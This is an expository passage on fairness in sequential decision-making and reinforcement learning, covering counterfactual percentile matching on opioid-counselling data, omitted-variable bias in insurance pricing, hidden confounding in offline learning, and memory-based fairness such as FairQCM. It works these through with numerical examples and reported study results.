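The step from 5 to 7 assumes that the noise adds the same amount to the score in every group. That assumption fails if, for example, one group uses a wider part of the pain scale than another. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) matches percentiles instead.

Suppose first scores are spread evenly between 2 and 6 among Hispanic patients and between 2 and 10 among the others. The averages are still 4 and 6. A Hispanic patient's score of 5 is at the

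(5 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 75th percentile

of her group. The 75th percentile of the other group is 2 + 0.75 × 8 = 8, so her new state is (5, 8). A non-Hispanic patient who reports 8 gets the same list. Under the additive method, the first patient's list would be (5, 7) and the second patient's would be (6, 8). The agent could then give different calls to two patients who stand at the same point in their groups.

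In later weeks, the method finds the percentile of the patient's score among people in her own group who had the same previous score and the same call. It then takes the score at that percentile among people in the other group who had the same call and whose previous score equals her counterfactual previous score.

Percentile matching is correct if a single noise variable drives each score and a higher value of it always means a higher score, in every group. Zhang and colleagues consider this plausible when the noise is the pain a patient feels. It is less plausible when some factor raises scores in one group and lowers them in another. Scores recorded in whole numbers also fit the assumption poorly, because patients with different levels of pain then share a score. Additive noise meets the condition, and the two methods then agree. Percentile matching is more general, but it has to estimate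 many percentiles for each state variable (99 in most of the experiments), while the additive method needs only an average.

With limited data, both methods leave some unfairness, but both papers prove upper bounds on it that tighten as the counterfactual estimates improve. The proofs assume, among other things, that the best action is rarely nearly tied with another, because near a tie a small error in a score can change which action is chosen.

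### Results in simulations

Both teams measure unfairness as the share of decisions that would have been different had the person belonged to another group. With more than two groups, they use the largest share for any pair. The score runs from 0 to 1, and choosing at random scores 0 because it ignores the patient.

In a simulation where the true counterfactuals were known and the noise was not additive, quantile matching was fairer than every method except random choice. With 1,000 simulated people and 20 decisions each, it scored about 0.04. The additive method was less fair, and its results varied considerably between runs. Two one-shot methods adapted to the problem were also less fair, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the methods treating each step separately. When the noise was additive, the two sequential methods did about equally well. Policies that used the attribute openly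 earned the highest returns in both settings, so fairness meant lower returns.

Zhang and colleagues also deliberately violated their own assumptions. In one environment, they increased a second source of noise, and the unfairness of quantile matching levelled off at about 0.1. With 20 state variables, the method needed larger samples to become reasonably fair, probably because errors build up across the variables.

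### The PowerED study

The PowerED data cover 207 patients over 12 weeks. Each week the agent chose between a recorded call of under five minutes, a recorded call of five to ten minutes and a 20-minute call with a live counsellor. In the reanalysis, the state consists of a pain score and a score for how much pain interferes with daily life. The reward is 7 minus the patient's self-reported risk score for opioid misuse. Wang and colleagues found that a policy whose state included the protected attribute tended to give more treatment to patients who were younger, more educated, non-Hispanic or male.

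The table gives the unfairness scores that Zhang and colleagues report. The last two columns come from a simulator that they fitted to the same data, in which the counterfactuals are known.

| Attribute | In the state | Removed | Additive method | Quantile matching | Simulator: removed | Simulator: quantile matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
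| Sex | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Education | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Age | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

In the patient data, removing ethnicity from the state eliminated well over half of the measured unfairness, and quantile matching eliminated much of the rest. For sex, removal did slightly better than matching. Zhang and colleagues suggest that sex may have little to do with the pain scores, so matching had almost nothing to correct and added estimation errors.

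Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in these scores. Nobody knows what a real patient would have reported as a member of another group, so they estimated the missing values with their own quantile method and judged every policy by the result. This test favors policies trained on similar estimates. Wang and colleagues had estimated the values with a different model. In their analysis the additive method beat removal for ethnicity, by 0.16 to 0.21, but in the 2026 analysis it did not. Although the two analyses also differ in other ways, the ranking may well depend on whose counterfactuals the analyst uses.

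The simulator avoids this problem, although it is only a model of the patients. In the simulator, the order of the two methods reverses for ethnicity, where removal is slightly fairer than matching, and for sex, where matching is slightly fairer. Matching is fairer than removal in both tests only for education and age, so the evidence for matching is stronger for those attributes than for ethnicity, the attribute that motivated the work.

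The score also treats all changes of action alike, so a patient who would have had a five-minute recording instead of a ten-minute one counts as much as one who loses a live call.

The estimated returns can hardly show how much a fairness requirement reduces the benefit to patients, because even choosing calls at random lowered them so little. For ethnicity, the estimated return was 57.26 with quantile matching, 57.36 with removal and 56.92 with random choice. For all four attributes, no method beat random choice by as much as half a point, and the differences were smaller than the standard deviation between repeated runs. Wang and colleagues conclude that their method improved access to counsellors without significantly reducing the benefit to patients as a group, but these returns are weak evidence for the second part of that conclusion. The reward also leaves out the counsellors' time,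 which the trial was meant to save.

Results were similar on a second dataset of 1,565 medical interns, to whom an agent could send a weekly notification meant to improve their mood. Removing sex from the state gave an unfairness of 0.07, and quantile matching gave 0.06.

### What it means to switch someone's race or sex

It is unclear what changes when an analyst sets a patient's ethnicity to another value. Ethnicity can involve ancestry, upbringing, language and how other people treat someone, and a patient who differed in all of these might not be recognisably the same person. Both methods settle this by assuming that the attribute is the first cause in the model and is independent of the noise, so they count any difference in scores between groups as an effect of the attribute.

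Percentile matching suits the case where Hispanic patients feel as much pain as others but report less. It works less well if older patients report more pain because they are in more pain. It would still pair a young patient at the 75th percentile of the young with an old patient at the 75th percentile of the old, and the agent would have to treat them alike. It is impossible to tell from the pain scores alone whether a difference between groups reflects under-reporting or a real difference in need. The method would also treat a difference caused by who enrolled in the trial as an effect of the attribute.

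In *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example from university admissions. A female applicant scored 59 on a test and would have scored 50 if she had been male. Counterfactual fairness gives her the same chance of admission as her male counterpart with 50. A rule of equal treatment for equal scores gives her the same chance as a man with 59. A university cannot follow both rules and also prefer a man with 59 to a man with 50. Which rule is fairer depends on why the scores differ. If men's scores were lower because of barriers at school, many people would want the university to correct for that, but they might object if the difference reflected how hard applicants had worked.

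The methods also need the protected attribute when making a decision. The counselling agent cannot compute a patient's list without knowing her group, whereas an insurer that uses discrimination-free prices needs the attribute only in its loss data. The agent also has to store last week's list to calculate the next one. In the percentile example, a Hispanic patient who reports 5 gets the list (5, 8), while a non-Hispanic patient who reports 5 gets (3.5, 5). The agent may therefore give them different calls for the same reported pain. Where the law forbids any use of the attribute in individual decisions, this would probably count as direct discrimination, as with the rank-based corrections to insurance prices.

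### Making the groups' decision problems alike

A designer can also change the state and reward without asking what would have happened to anyone in another group. Rezaei-Shoshtari, Yurchyk and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics*, try to make the decision problem behave alike for every group. A bisimulation metric measures how differently two states behave, counting both their immediate rewards and the states that follow. For a person in state s and group g and another in state s′ and group g′, the distance under a policy is

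d = |R(s, g) − R(s′, g′)| + γ W(next states).

R is the expected reward under the policy. W is the smallest average distance, measured by d, that can be achieved by pairing next states from one distribution with next states from the other. The definition of d is therefore recursive, and one can compute d by starting from a guess and applying the formula repeatedly.

Suppose a lender always earns 0.02 more each month from an applicant in one group than from a similar applicant in the other, and γ = 0.9. The distance d between the two applicants is then given by d = 0.02 + 0.9d, so d = 0.2. The expected returns from the two applicants can differ by at most d, so reducing the distance between groups limits the gap in returns. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues define demographic parity in terms of returns, while the lending definition given earlier uses approval rates.

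Their algorithm reduces the distance in two ways. It adds a learned correction, which may depend on the group, to the original reward. It also adjusts how the observations change over time, much as a bank might override a credit score in certain circumstances. Because the groups' states may hardly overlap, it compares people who fall in the same quartile of their own groups. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then learns from the adjusted problem without a fairness constraint. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues compare this to regulation, which changes the conditions under which a bank seeks profit. They report that the method outperformed strong alternatives in simulations of lending and college admissions.

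This approach does not need a causal model of the protected attribute, but the agent still has to observe the attribute. The mathematical guarantee limits only the gap in returns that include the correction. If a lender earns 0.10 per loan in one group and 0.04 in the other, a correction of 0.06 makes the corrected returns equal but leaves the lender's actual earnings unchanged. The gap in actual earnings shrinks only if the correction leads the agent to a different policy, which has to be checked by experiment. Even if the lender earns the same from both groups, borrowers in one group may still do worse than those in the other.

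### Fair actions and fair outcomes

Counterfactual fairness, as the PowerED analyses use it, applies to which call a patient gets. It does not require the call to help patients in each group equally. Bian and colleagues call fairness in the choice of call action fairness and fairness in its benefit outcome fairness, and they study policies that aim for both. Their theory covers single decisions, not effects that build up over time.

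One example is a job training programme that admits men and women at the same rate, although some participants cannot finish because of caring duties or the cost of transport. Suppose that among applicants with the same features, training raises the chance of finding a job from 0.3 to 0.6 for men and from 0.2 to 0.5 for women. Training adds 0.3 for both groups, so admitting them at the same rate always leaves men ahead by 0.1. To equalise the outcomes, the programme would have to admit women at a rate 33 percentage points higher than men.

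Now suppose that untrained women have a 0.4 chance of finding a job. Men's chance is 0.1 higher than women's with training and 0.1 lower without it. If the programme admits half of each group, both have an average chance of 0.45, and the policy is fair in both senses. Bian and colleagues prove that with two groups and two actions, such a policy exists only if, among people with the same features, neither group is ahead under both actions. This condition is demanding because a group with worse prospects will often have them whatever the decision maker does.

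When no policy is fair in both senses, their method looks for policies where reducing one kind of unfairness would increase the other, and picks the one with the highest return. They applied it to 335 applicants to an entrepreneurship programme, with sex as the protected attribute and work in a start-up as the outcome. Both unfairness measures are average squared differences between men and women with the same features. Without a limit on places, the best policy was to admit everyone, so they capped admissions at the original 179.

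| Policy | Expected share in start-ups | Action unfairness | Outcome unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest return | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Both kinds of fairness | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Action fairness only | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The combined method removed most of the action unfairness and half of the outcome unfairness with almost no loss of return. The policy that aimed only at fair actions was fairer on both measures but had a much lower return. The combined method picks from the fairest available compromises, so it should not have been less fair on both measures. The likely reason is that it tolerates some extra unfairness to allow for estimation error, and this allowance is large with 335 people.

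Bian and colleagues also tested the method on 18,276 Belgian motor insurance records, where the action was to classify a driver as low or high risk. The method cut action unfairness from 0.33 to 0.03 and outcome unfairness from 1.14 to 0.18, compared with the policy with the highest return. The records contained no premiums, so the researchers generated them and adjusted them by gender. This adjustment may have created some of the outcome unfairness that the method removed.

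## When the state leaves out a real cause of the outcome

The car insurer in Kusner and colleagues' example overcharges owners of red cars because it cannot observe aggressive driving. Averaging prices over groups with fixed weights would not give the insurer that information, and a careful driver with a red car would still overpay. The insurer has to add information to the state to correct that error.

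### How an omission biases a price

Suppose an outcome y depends on a recorded variable x and an unrecorded variable z,

y = bx + gz,

and that z rises on average by k for each unit of x. An analyst who fits a line to x alone gets the coefficient

b + gk

instead of b. The extra term gk is the effect of z, which the line attributes to x. It vanishes only if z has no effect on the outcome (g = 0) or does not vary with x (k = 0).

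Suppose an insurer's expected loss is 50 for each weekly hour of night driving and nothing else matters. The insurer does not record the hours. Members of group a average 1 hour and members of group b average 3, wherever they live. As before, group b makes up 80% of North and 20% of South. A model with only neighbourhood as input gives

North: 50 × (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1) = 130

South: 50 × (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1) = 70.

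In the formula, x is 1 for North and 0 for South, b is 0, g is 50 and k is 1.2, so living in North appears to cost 60. A North driver who never drives at night pays 130, although their true cost is 0.

If the insurer records the hours and charges 50 per hour, neighbourhood no longer affects the price, and group membership adds nothing to the prediction. Without the hours, expected losses are 50 in group a and 150 in group b, and weighting them by population gives a discrimination-free price of 100 for everyone. This also removes the effect of neighbourhood, but the driver who stays at home at night still pays 100.

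In the earlier example, the expected loss was 100 in group a and 200 in group b because of group membership itself. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* describes this kind of proxy discrimination as omitted-variable bias in which the protected attribute is the omitted variable. In the example, g is 100 and k is 0.6, so their product is again 60. But adding this omitted variable to the price would be direct discrimination, so the remedy is to remove information from the price rather than add it, as we did for night driving.

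An insurer cannot tell which case it faces from average losses by neighbourhood and group, because the differences are 60 and 100 in both. Even with more variables, statistical association may not be enough to tell. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) points out that an auditor looking for omitted-variable bias may find that either of two variables is a proxy for the other, depending on which one the auditor starts with.

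Recording the hours also widens the gap between the groups. Under the neighbourhood prices, group a pays 82 on average and group b pays 118. With hours recorded, they pay 50 and 150. Drivers with the same hours pay the same, so conditional demographic parity holds if hours count as a legitimate risk factor, but the violation of demographic parity is larger. If members of group b drive at night because more of them work night shifts, some people would dispute that hours are a legitimate factor.

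### Mileage and sex in Spain

Opponents of sex-based motor premiums have long argued that the premiums omit a causal variable, mileage. According to *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance* (2022), they held that women's claims cost less because women drive less, and that sex is only a biased approximation of mileage.

Ayuso, Guillen and Pérez-Marín (2016), in *Telematics and Gender Discrimination*, studied 8,198 Spanish drivers under 30 whose cars carried GPS recorders. They modelled the logarithm of the time to a driver's first at-fault accident. Their model first controlled for driving experience, the car's age and the shares of urban, night-time and speeding kilometres. The coefficient for men was −0.118 (p = 0.02), so men had their first at-fault accident about 11% sooner. When they added kilometres per day, the coefficient became 0.017 (p = 0.74).

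The linear formula nearly reproduces the change. Men drove 34.0 km a day and women 28.1, so k is 5.9, and each daily kilometre had a coefficient of −0.0231. That gives

b + gk = 0.017 − 0.0231 × 5.9 = −0.119.

The match is approximate because the model has other variables, but it shows that mileage can account for almost all of the apparent effect of sex. The sample included only young people who had chosen this kind of policy, and the data recorded only the main driver of each car. In a related paper, Ayuso, Guillén and Pérez Marín found that driving patterns affect men's and women's risk differently. An insurer that estimates a single effect of driving patterns for both sexes may therefore still misprice policies for one sex.

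### People who look alike to the agent

When a cause is missing from the observations in a partially observable MDP, people in different true states produce the same observation, so an agent without a useful history has to treat them alike. This can be unfair if the observations are less precise for one group, even if they are unbiased.

Suppose half of the applicants in each of two groups repay with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.5. The lender's break-even point is 0.8, and its only information is a credit score that is either high or low. The score classifies 90% of group a correctly but only 70% of group b. A high score then means a repayment probability of

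group a: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86

group b: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78.

A lender that knows how precise the score is in each group approves half of group a and nobody in group b, although the groups are equally creditworthy. If the break-even point were 0.6, the imprecision would help group b. A low score would mean 0.54 in group a and 0.62 in group b, so the lender would approve everyone in group b and still half of group a.

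In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) measured this difference in the US mortgage market using credit reports on 50 million people. They estimated that the noise in a widely used credit score had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. Training a separate model for each group barely reduced the gap in accuracy. Differences in the credit reports, such as having few loans or a short history, explained about half of the gap. In their simulations, making the scores equally precise cut the gap in approval rates by up to half. The simulations depend on an economic model of how lenders decide, but the small improvement from separate models is direct evidence that a better algorithm alone would not have solved the problem.

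The same observation can also mean different things in different groups. Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, model lending and hiring as a partially observable MDP in which qualification is hidden and equally qualified people from different groups may have different features. Without a fairness constraint, a lender requires the same minimum probability of being qualified in both groups, which can mean requiring a different credit score in each. They prove that requiring equal approval rates or equal opportunity can narrow or widen the gap in qualification over time, depending partly on how features reflect qualification in each group.

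### Logged decisions by people who knew more

An offline algorithm may learn from the decisions of doctors or loan officers who knew something the records leave out. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) defines an unmeasured confounder as a hidden factor that affects both the recorded action and the reward or next state. If z is such a factor, the average return in the records weights the values of z by P(z | x, a), as in the earlier case of loan officers who could see the protected attribute. For an agent that chooses actions from x alone, the weights should be P(z | x) instead.

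Suppose half of the applicants with a certain file have secure jobs, in group a and group b alike. A loan is worth 0.15 to the lender if the job is secure and −0.20 if not, and the file does not mention it. Officers ask applicants from group a about their jobs and approve 90% of those with secure jobs and 10% of the rest. They don't ask applicants from group b and approve them at random. The recorded loans are worth on average

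group a: 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × (−0.20) = 0.115

group b: 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × (−0.20) = −0.025.

An agent that can infer the group would approve everyone with this file in group a and refuse everyone with it in group b, although the two groups are identical. It would also lose 0.025 on each loan to group a, because it lacks the job information that the officers asked for. Fixed weights average the two wrong values to 0.045, so the agent would approve everyone, still at a loss. Over several steps the error spreads, because the agent also learns from these records how borrowers' files change after a loan.

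More records from the same officers would not help. *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (2023) treats confounding as a structural bias, separate from the errors that offline methods usually reduce by being cautious about actions that are rare in the data. Standard evaluation can also miss confounding, which *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) warns may hide harm done by a policy.

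This error can be serious in treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, found that confounding between treatment and mortality biased learned policies against aggressive treatment, since patients who receive the most treatment also tend to be the most likely to die. Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, studied a different hidden variable, the decision to move a patient to comfort care. Doctors reduce drugs that support blood pressure when this happens, but the records used in the study have no label for the decision.

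Ren and Liao changed only each patient's lactate level, a sign of worsening shock, in the inputs to two models. Guidelines call for more treatment as lactate rises. The first model, which was trained to imitate doctors' doses and had past doses among its inputs, cut treatment by about 15% when lactate was raised to moderate to high levels. The second, which had no access to past doses and used several other corrections, increased treatment by about 10%. Yet the first model scored better on standard measures, with a much smaller imitation error and a slightly higher estimated return. Comfort care is a plausible explanation for the first model's cut, but it is untested because the data don't record comfort care. The two models also differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of past doses.

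The experiment did not compare groups of patients. But if doctors moved patients from one ethnic group to comfort care more often than other patients in the same recorded condition, an agent that could infer ethnicity might learn to give that group less treatment, including patients who wanted full treatment.

### What an analyst can do without the missing variable

One option is to find variation in past decisions that is unrelated to the hidden cause. Blattner and Nelson used a pattern in US bank lending: banks lend more readily just before regulators examine their record of serving local communities. The timing of an examination affects who gets a loan but should not affect whether an applicant can repay, which makes it what economists call an instrument. Liao and colleagues combine instruments with proxies for the hidden cause across several datasets, none of which would be enough by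 itself.

Another option is to assume a limit on how strongly the hidden variable influenced past decisions and plan for the worst case within that limit, as *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) does. This caution can itself be unfair. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (Lee, Padh and colleagues, 2026) observes that a risk-averse bank may prefer applicants it is more certain about, even when the average payoff is equal. Suppose two applicants each have a predicted repayment probability of 0.82, with a margin of error of 0.01 for one and 0.05 for the other. A lender that requires the low end of the range to exceed 0.8 refuses the second, who is more likely to come from a group with little data. Lee and colleagues also consider the opposite rule, which approves applicants if the high end exceeds the threshold, much as the algorithm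 in the hiring study favoured uncertain candidates. In their simulations, however, exploring among uncertain applicants gave results very similar to simpler methods.

Sometimes an analyst can establish unfairness without knowing the hidden variable at all. Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, ask what share of the patients who would die without a treatment actually receive it. Records from before the treatment existed show how many would die. If that share is r and doctors now treat a share t, the treatment rate among those patients lies between

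(t + r − 1) / r and t / r,

with negative values replaced by 0 and values above 1 by 1. Suppose 90 of every 100 patients in each of two groups would die untreated, and doctors treat 50 in one group and 30 in the other. At most 10 treatments in each group went to patients who would have lived anyway. The rate among those who needed treatment is therefore 44% to 56% in the first group and 22% to 33% in the second, whatever the doctors knew. The ranges do not overlap, so no hidden variable can explain the gap away.

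The method assumes that the risk without treatment has not changed since the earlier records. The ranges are wide when few patients would die, but calculating them separately for patients with different recorded features can narrow them. In a study of the COVID-19 drug Paxlovid, Byun and colleagues therefore also assumed a limit on the strength of the hidden variable. They found a racial inequity that confounders could not explain even if they were as strong as important recorded variables.

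Auditors of prices and decisions face the same problem. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) calls omitted-variable bias "the rule rather than the exception" in regression tests for discrimination. Park, Kang and colleagues (2022) calculate how strong an omitted variable would have to be to change a finding about disparities in *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Decomposition Analysis*.

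### What it costs to add the variable

Lee and colleagues recommend fixing gaps in data by collecting more data where a group is under-represented and better data where the features measure the wrong thing. Car insurers can get better data through telematics, in which a device in the car or an app on the driver's phone records distance, braking and time of day.

*Balancing Risk Assessment and Social Fairness* (Boucher and Pigeon, 2024) tested whether telematics records of driving could replace sensitive rating factors, using 100,000 synthetic policies modelled on a Canadian insurer's data. With driving data in the model, age, sex and marital status lost most or all of their remaining influence on predicted claims. Territory also lost most of its influence, and credit score lost some. In the same analysis of the insurer's real data, territory and credit score lost much less influence. Those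 two factors are most often suspected of standing in for race, but the data did not include race, so the study cannot show whether telematics reduces racial disparities.

Only 10% to 15% of the insurer's customers had chosen telematics. According to Boucher and Pigeon, they were mostly technology enthusiasts and young or risky drivers looking for a discount, so a model fitted to them may not suit everybody else. An insurer also has to set a price for people who refuse to share their data. If those who seldom drive at night agree to share and the rest refuse, the average cost of insuring those who refuse goes up, and a careful driver who refuses for the sake of privacy pays more.

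The new variables can also be proxies. Boucher and Pigeon's data include the share of driving on each day of the week, and a driver who never uses the car on Saturdays may be an observant Jew. A full GPS trace also reveals where someone lives, works and worships. An insurer that charges for night driving needs only the weekly total, which the device could calculate without sending any locations.

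Adding one missing cause can also make a price less fair if another is still missing. With two omitted variables, the bias is g₁k₁ + g₂k₂, and the terms can offset each other if they have opposite signs. Suppose South drivers also spend more time on motorways, which adds 60 to their average loss. The insurer records neither night driving nor motorway use, so the price is 130 in both neighbourhoods. If it starts recording only night driving, even South drivers who never use a motorway will pay 60 more than North drivers with the same night hours.

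Cevolini and Esposito (2022) raise a broader objection that applies even when the data are perfect. Insurance makes risks bearable by spreading them over many people, but pricing by individual behaviour could leave each person to bear their own. A nurse who drives six hours a week at night would pay 300 if those hours were recorded, instead of the 130 or 70 charged under the neighbourhood model.

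## Storing the record of past treatment in the state

In the insurance and lending examples, the state omits facts about a person that the agent did not observe, such as night driving and job security. The state can also omit the agent's own past decisions. Whether it is fair to give the next loan or vaccine dose to one group may depend on who got the earlier ones, which a description of the present often does not show.

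### Equal totals, unequal timing

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, give the example of 80,000 vaccine doses for two countries, A and B. The more economical plan sends 20,000 doses a month to A for two months, then 20,000 a month to B for two months. Another plan sends each country 10,000 a month. Each country gets 40,000 doses under either plan, but under the economical one B gets nothing for the first two months, and people there may fall ill in the meantime. The table shows how many thousand doses A is ahead of B at the end of each month under these two plans and a third, which supplies A, B, B and A in turn.

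| Plan | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, B | 20 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Both countries every month | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, B, A | 20 | 0 | −20 | 0 |

At the start of month 3, the state might contain only the warehouse stock and road conditions. Sending the next 20,000 doses to B is fair if A received the first 40,000 and unfair if B did. Fairness here is non-Markovian, meaning it depends on the history as well as the current state and action. COVAX, the international programme for sharing COVID-19 vaccines, aimed for countries to progress at the same rate, and its allocation algorithm took past deliveries as an input.

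Alamdari and colleagues define four kinds of fairness, which differ in when they are assessed. Long-term fairness is assessed only at the end of the process, so the three plans are equally fair. Periodic fairness is assessed at regular intervals. With a check every two months, the third plan is as fair as the even one, while the first shows a lead of 40,000 doses. Anytime fairness is assessed after every step, which also reveals the uneven months of the third plan. Bounded fairness is assessed when a condition is met, such as the delivery of another million doses.

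### The parts of a fairness scheme

To state such a requirement exactly, a designer specifies a fairness scheme with three parts. The status function U takes the history so far and gives a number for each person or country, such as the doses received. The filter B equals 1 at the moments that call for an assessment and 0 at all others. The combining rule W_ex turns the statuses at those moments into one score, with higher scores for fairer histories. If the filter selects the times t₁ to t_k, a history h has the score

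W_ex(U(h up to t₁), …, U(h up to t_k)),

and the score of a policy is the average score of the histories it produces.

The combining rule determines whether one unfair period can make up for another. One rule scores each month separately and then averages the scores. The average gap is 20,000 doses under the first plan, 10,000 under the third and zero under the even plan. Another rule adds up each country's position over time before comparing countries. Under the third plan, B is 10,000 doses below the two-country average in month 1 and 10,000 above it in month 3. These differences cancel, so the third plan scores as well as the even one. That may be acceptable for doughnuts, but extra doses in month 3 do not help people in B who fell ill in month 1.

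A designer who wants fairness at every step might prefer a strict rule to a score. A common standard for indivisible items is that nobody would prefer another person's share after one item is removed from it. If the items are identical, taking turns always meets this standard. *Temporal Fair Division* (2026) notes that when three or more people value the items differently, it may be impossible to meet the standard after each item arrives. According to *Minimizing Cumulative Envy in Allocating a Sequence of Items* (2026), deciding whether a suitable allocation exists is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for all cases. That paper instead minimises total envy over time, which still ranks the options when none is fair throughout.

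### Adding a memory

Alamdari and colleagues explain the remedy with an example in which a server hands out 24 doughnuts, one at a time, to three children, A, B and C, who eat them immediately. When one doughnut is left, the children may have had 8, 8 and 7, in which case the last should go to C, or 7, 8 and 8, in which case it should go to A. The two situations look identical, so no policy that uses only the visible state can be right in both.

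The solution is to add a memory m to the state s. The memory has a starting value and an update rule,

m′ = μ(m, a, s′),

which calculates the new memory from the old one, the action and the next state. For the doughnuts, m starts at (0, 0, 0) and the rule adds 1 to the count of the child who was served. The environment works exactly as before, but the agent now sees the pair (s, m), and the status of each child is a function of that pair.

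If the combining rule gives each moment a score W and adds up the scores, the designer can use

reward = W(U(s′, m′)) × B(s′, m′).

The undiscounted return over a fixed number of steps is then the fairness score, and any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can try to maximise it. The filter may need its own memory. For example, the agent needs a counter that runs from 0 to 11 and then resets to assess fairness after every dozen doughnuts.

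Some rules for combining scores over time require the agent to store additional information. For example, if the designer judges a process by its worst moment, the agent must also store the worst score so far, because the best next action can depend on whether a worse moment has already occurred.

### When a finite memory is enough

Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory can supply the status if two conditions hold. The status must have finitely many possible values, and for each value, a machine with a fixed number of internal settings must be able to determine whether the status has that value by reading the history one event at a time. They prove this by running these machines side by side and using their combined settings as the memory.

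The converse also holds, because any finite memory that supplies the status forms a machine of this kind when combined with the state. A status that fails either condition therefore needs unlimited memory.

For example, the identity of the last child served meets both conditions. If the supply of doughnuts never ends, the number each child has had fails the first condition because it can grow without limit. Whether A and B have had the same number of doughnuts has only two possible values, but it fails the second condition. To keep track of it, a machine would have to store A's lead over B, which can also grow without limit.

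With 24 doughnuts all of these are finite, but the memory can still be large. After up to T doughnuts, the number of possible records for three children is

(T + 1)(T + 2)(T + 3) / 6,

which is 455 for 12 doughnuts, 2,925 for 24 and 20,825 for 48. For five people and up to 100 doughnuts, the corresponding number is about 97 million.

A designer can shrink the memory by storing only how many more doughnuts each child has received than the child with the fewest. This reduces the number of possible records from 2,925 to 901. The differences are enough to judge whether the counts are equal, but not to compute a score that also depends on how many doughnuts the children have received, because 2 doughnuts each and 8 doughnuts each are both stored as (0, 0, 0).

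### Replaying one experience under many records

A large memory slows learning because the agent rarely meets each combination of state and memory. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates the value of each action in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken part of the way towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, the same target as in fitted Q iteration. When the state includes a memory, each pair (s, m) has its own estimates, so handing a doughnut to B when the counts are (5, 3, 4) does not update the estimate for doing so when they are (6, 5, 5).

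Alamdari and colleagues' algorithm, FairQCM (Fair Q-Learning with Counterfactual Memories), applies each experience to other possible memories as well as the real one. It selects some alternative memories before the agent acts and observes the next state. Then, for the real memory and each alternative, it applies the update rule, calculates the reward and adjusts the estimate.

Suppose the score is the sum of ln(count + 1) over the children, a welfare function that gives more credit for serving a child who has had little. Serving the second child changes the real record from (5, 3, 4) to (5, 4, 4), with a reward of ln 6 + ln 5 + ln 5 = 5.01. Under the alternative (6, 5, 5), the same action leads to (6, 6, 5) and a reward of 5.68. In the tests of this algorithm, the alternatives gave each person one or two more doughnuts than the real record, so there were eight alternatives for three people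 and 32 for five.

These invented experiences are exact, unlike the counterfactual pain scores in the opioid study, which were estimates that nobody could check. Generating the experiences requires only arithmetic on the record, provided that the record does not affect what happens next in the environment. If children who have had few doughnuts stop coming to the shop, the invented experiences will be wrong unless the state already includes whatever keeps them away.

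FairQCM also chooses the alternatives before it sees the outcome, because an algorithm that added invented experiences only after a lottery win would make winning seem more likely than it is. Alamdari and colleagues prove that the version that stores its estimates in a table converges to the best policy if it keeps updating every action in every situation and its adjustments shrink at a suitable rate.

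### Doughnuts and loans in simulation

The first simulation has five customers, each of whom is at the counter with probability 0.8 at each step. The shop bakes one doughnut per step for 100 steps, and a doughnut offered to an absent customer goes to waste and earns no reward. Otherwise, the reward is the logarithmic score above.

Alamdari and colleagues compared neural network agents that differed mainly in their memories. One stored the full counts, one stored only each customer's lead over the lowest count, and one reset the counts to zero whenever they were equal. Another used a recurrent network, which learns its own summary of the past, instead of an explicit record. FairQCM stored the full counts and added 32 invented experiences per step. Over 1,000 episodes and ten runs of each method, it accumulated the most welfare of the learning methods. The recurrent network beat some of the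 other agents and learned more quickly not to waste doughnuts.

The second simulation adapts a lending model by Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018). Two groups have two applicants each, and the bank makes one loan at each of 40 steps. The applicants' probabilities of repaying start at 0.5 in group A and 0.9 in group B. A repaid loan earns the bank 1 and raises the borrower's probability by 0.1, while a default does the opposite. The probabilities stay between 0.2 and 0.9. The reward at each step is minus the difference between the numbers of loans made to the two groups so far. A penalty of 400 applies if the bank's final profit margin is below 10%. Every method reached the profit target, and FairQCM again had the best fairness score. It also did best when the changes in repayment probability varied randomly in size.

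The profit target was probably too low to reveal much about the conflict between profit and fairness. At the starting probabilities, a loan to group A earns nothing on average and a loan to group B earns 0.8, so lending equally to both groups earns 0.4 per loan. If the margin means profit per loan, that is four times the target.

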